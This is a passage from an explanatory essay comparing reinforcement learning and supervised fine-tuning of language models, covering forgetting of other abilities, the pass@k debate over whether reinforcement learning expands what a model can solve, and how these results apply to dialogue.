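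| Trained on | Gain on that task: SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO | Average loss on other tasks: SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The table is also relevant to Goldberg's argument about negative feedback. In this version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer gets zero reward and has no direct effect, while GRPO makes wrong answers less likely. Models trained with either method forgot little, but those trained with GRPO learned more, by a wide margin on Countdown. Negative feedback may therefore help a model learn, while on-policy data protects its existing abilities. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes, so the comparison doesn't isolate negative feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods and likewise found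 that the two using the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect differently. They treat a model's answers as a probability distribution with several peaks, one for old knowledge and another near the new task. Imitation must cover every example, so it shifts probability towards the new answers and takes some from the old peak. Reinforcement learning moves the nearby peak and leaves the old one alone. In their simulation, imitation lost 12% of the overlap with the old peak, while reinforcement learning lost almost none. With only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation, and it also began to forget when the new task lay far away.

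They also found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, weaker than Shenfeld and colleagues had found. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, fine-tuning on its own correct answers produced a KL divergence of 39 nats from the original model and lowered its scores on other tasks by 35 points. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48 nats but lowered those scores by only 29 points.

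That first result suggests that forgetting depends on more than the source of the data. A model's own correct answers should be close to the ideal examples in Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. This is probably because the researchers collected the answers only once, at the start, with at most five per prompt. A model that fits a few fixed samples closely can end up far from the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made no difference.

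InstructGPT's results seem to contradict this, since plain PPO lowered GPT-3's translation scores much more than supervised fine-tuning did. This may be partly because the PPO model had also improved much more on customers' prompts, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal performance. The kind of reward probably matters too. A policy that earns 1 for a correct answer has nothing more to gain once it is correct, but a preference score can nearly always go higher, so the policy keeps changing. On-policy data reduces how much of its other abilities a model loses in reaching a given level of performance, but a developer can still train the model past that level.

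### Answers the model never samples

Training on a model's own answers is limited because the reward can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this kind can make progress on a problem if the base model never produces a correct answer.

Researchers test what a model can reach with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance for one problem is:

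$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would score 45% on average and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one correct answer is enough, the trained model would score 50% and the base model 96%.

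Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), their results showed that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often improved a model's scores on the first attempt, but did not expand the set of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank it. The paper also reports that training on a stronger model's answers did expand that set. Imitating another model can introduce something new, which sampling from the model itself can't do directly.

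*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is less surprising given that it already succeeded on about 24% of single attempts. The paper concludes that short training mostly stabilises the form of an answer and so brings out existing ability, but sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

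Other researchers think the early experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. The measure can also reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Some of a base model's late successes may therefore be correct answers that followed bad reasoning.

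I think the two sides disagree less than it seems, because "never" depends on where the model is in its training. If a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 10 million attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to find a success. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve it about one time in nine. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the complete solution was in practice out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure before rewards on the hardest problems can teach it anything.

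The dispute continued in late 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes reinforcement learning's contribution in its subtitle as "a few decisions the base model would not make", which falls between selection and a new skill. Much of the evidence comes from small open models and fairly short runs, so it reveals little about the leading models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning.

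### From maths to dialogue

Most of these experiments used questions with a right answer, and not all of their results apply equally well to conversation. Scoring can't reinforce an answer the model never samples, but this limit should matter less in conversation, because a request for a story, for example, has many good answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, picking the best of many samples improved the results, which suggests that the model could already produce many of the better answers.

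The results on forgetting carry over to chat in at least one direction, since chat ability can survive reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues checked their models on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. After training on Countdown, an arithmetic task, it won 42.0% with reinforcement learning and none with supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't show that arithmetic ability survives training on chat, where the reward is a learned score that a policy can keep raising.

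Scores can't teach a model a fact it never produces. If it never produces the name of a film, the most it can learn is to admit that it doesn't know. Goldberg points out that scores can't teach this admission either if the model never writes "I don't know", because it then can't earn a reward for it. He suggests starting with some written examples of declining and continuing with reinforcement learning. Schulman similarly proposed using demonstrations to introduce behaviours such as expressing doubt or challenging a premise, and scores to teach the model when to use them.
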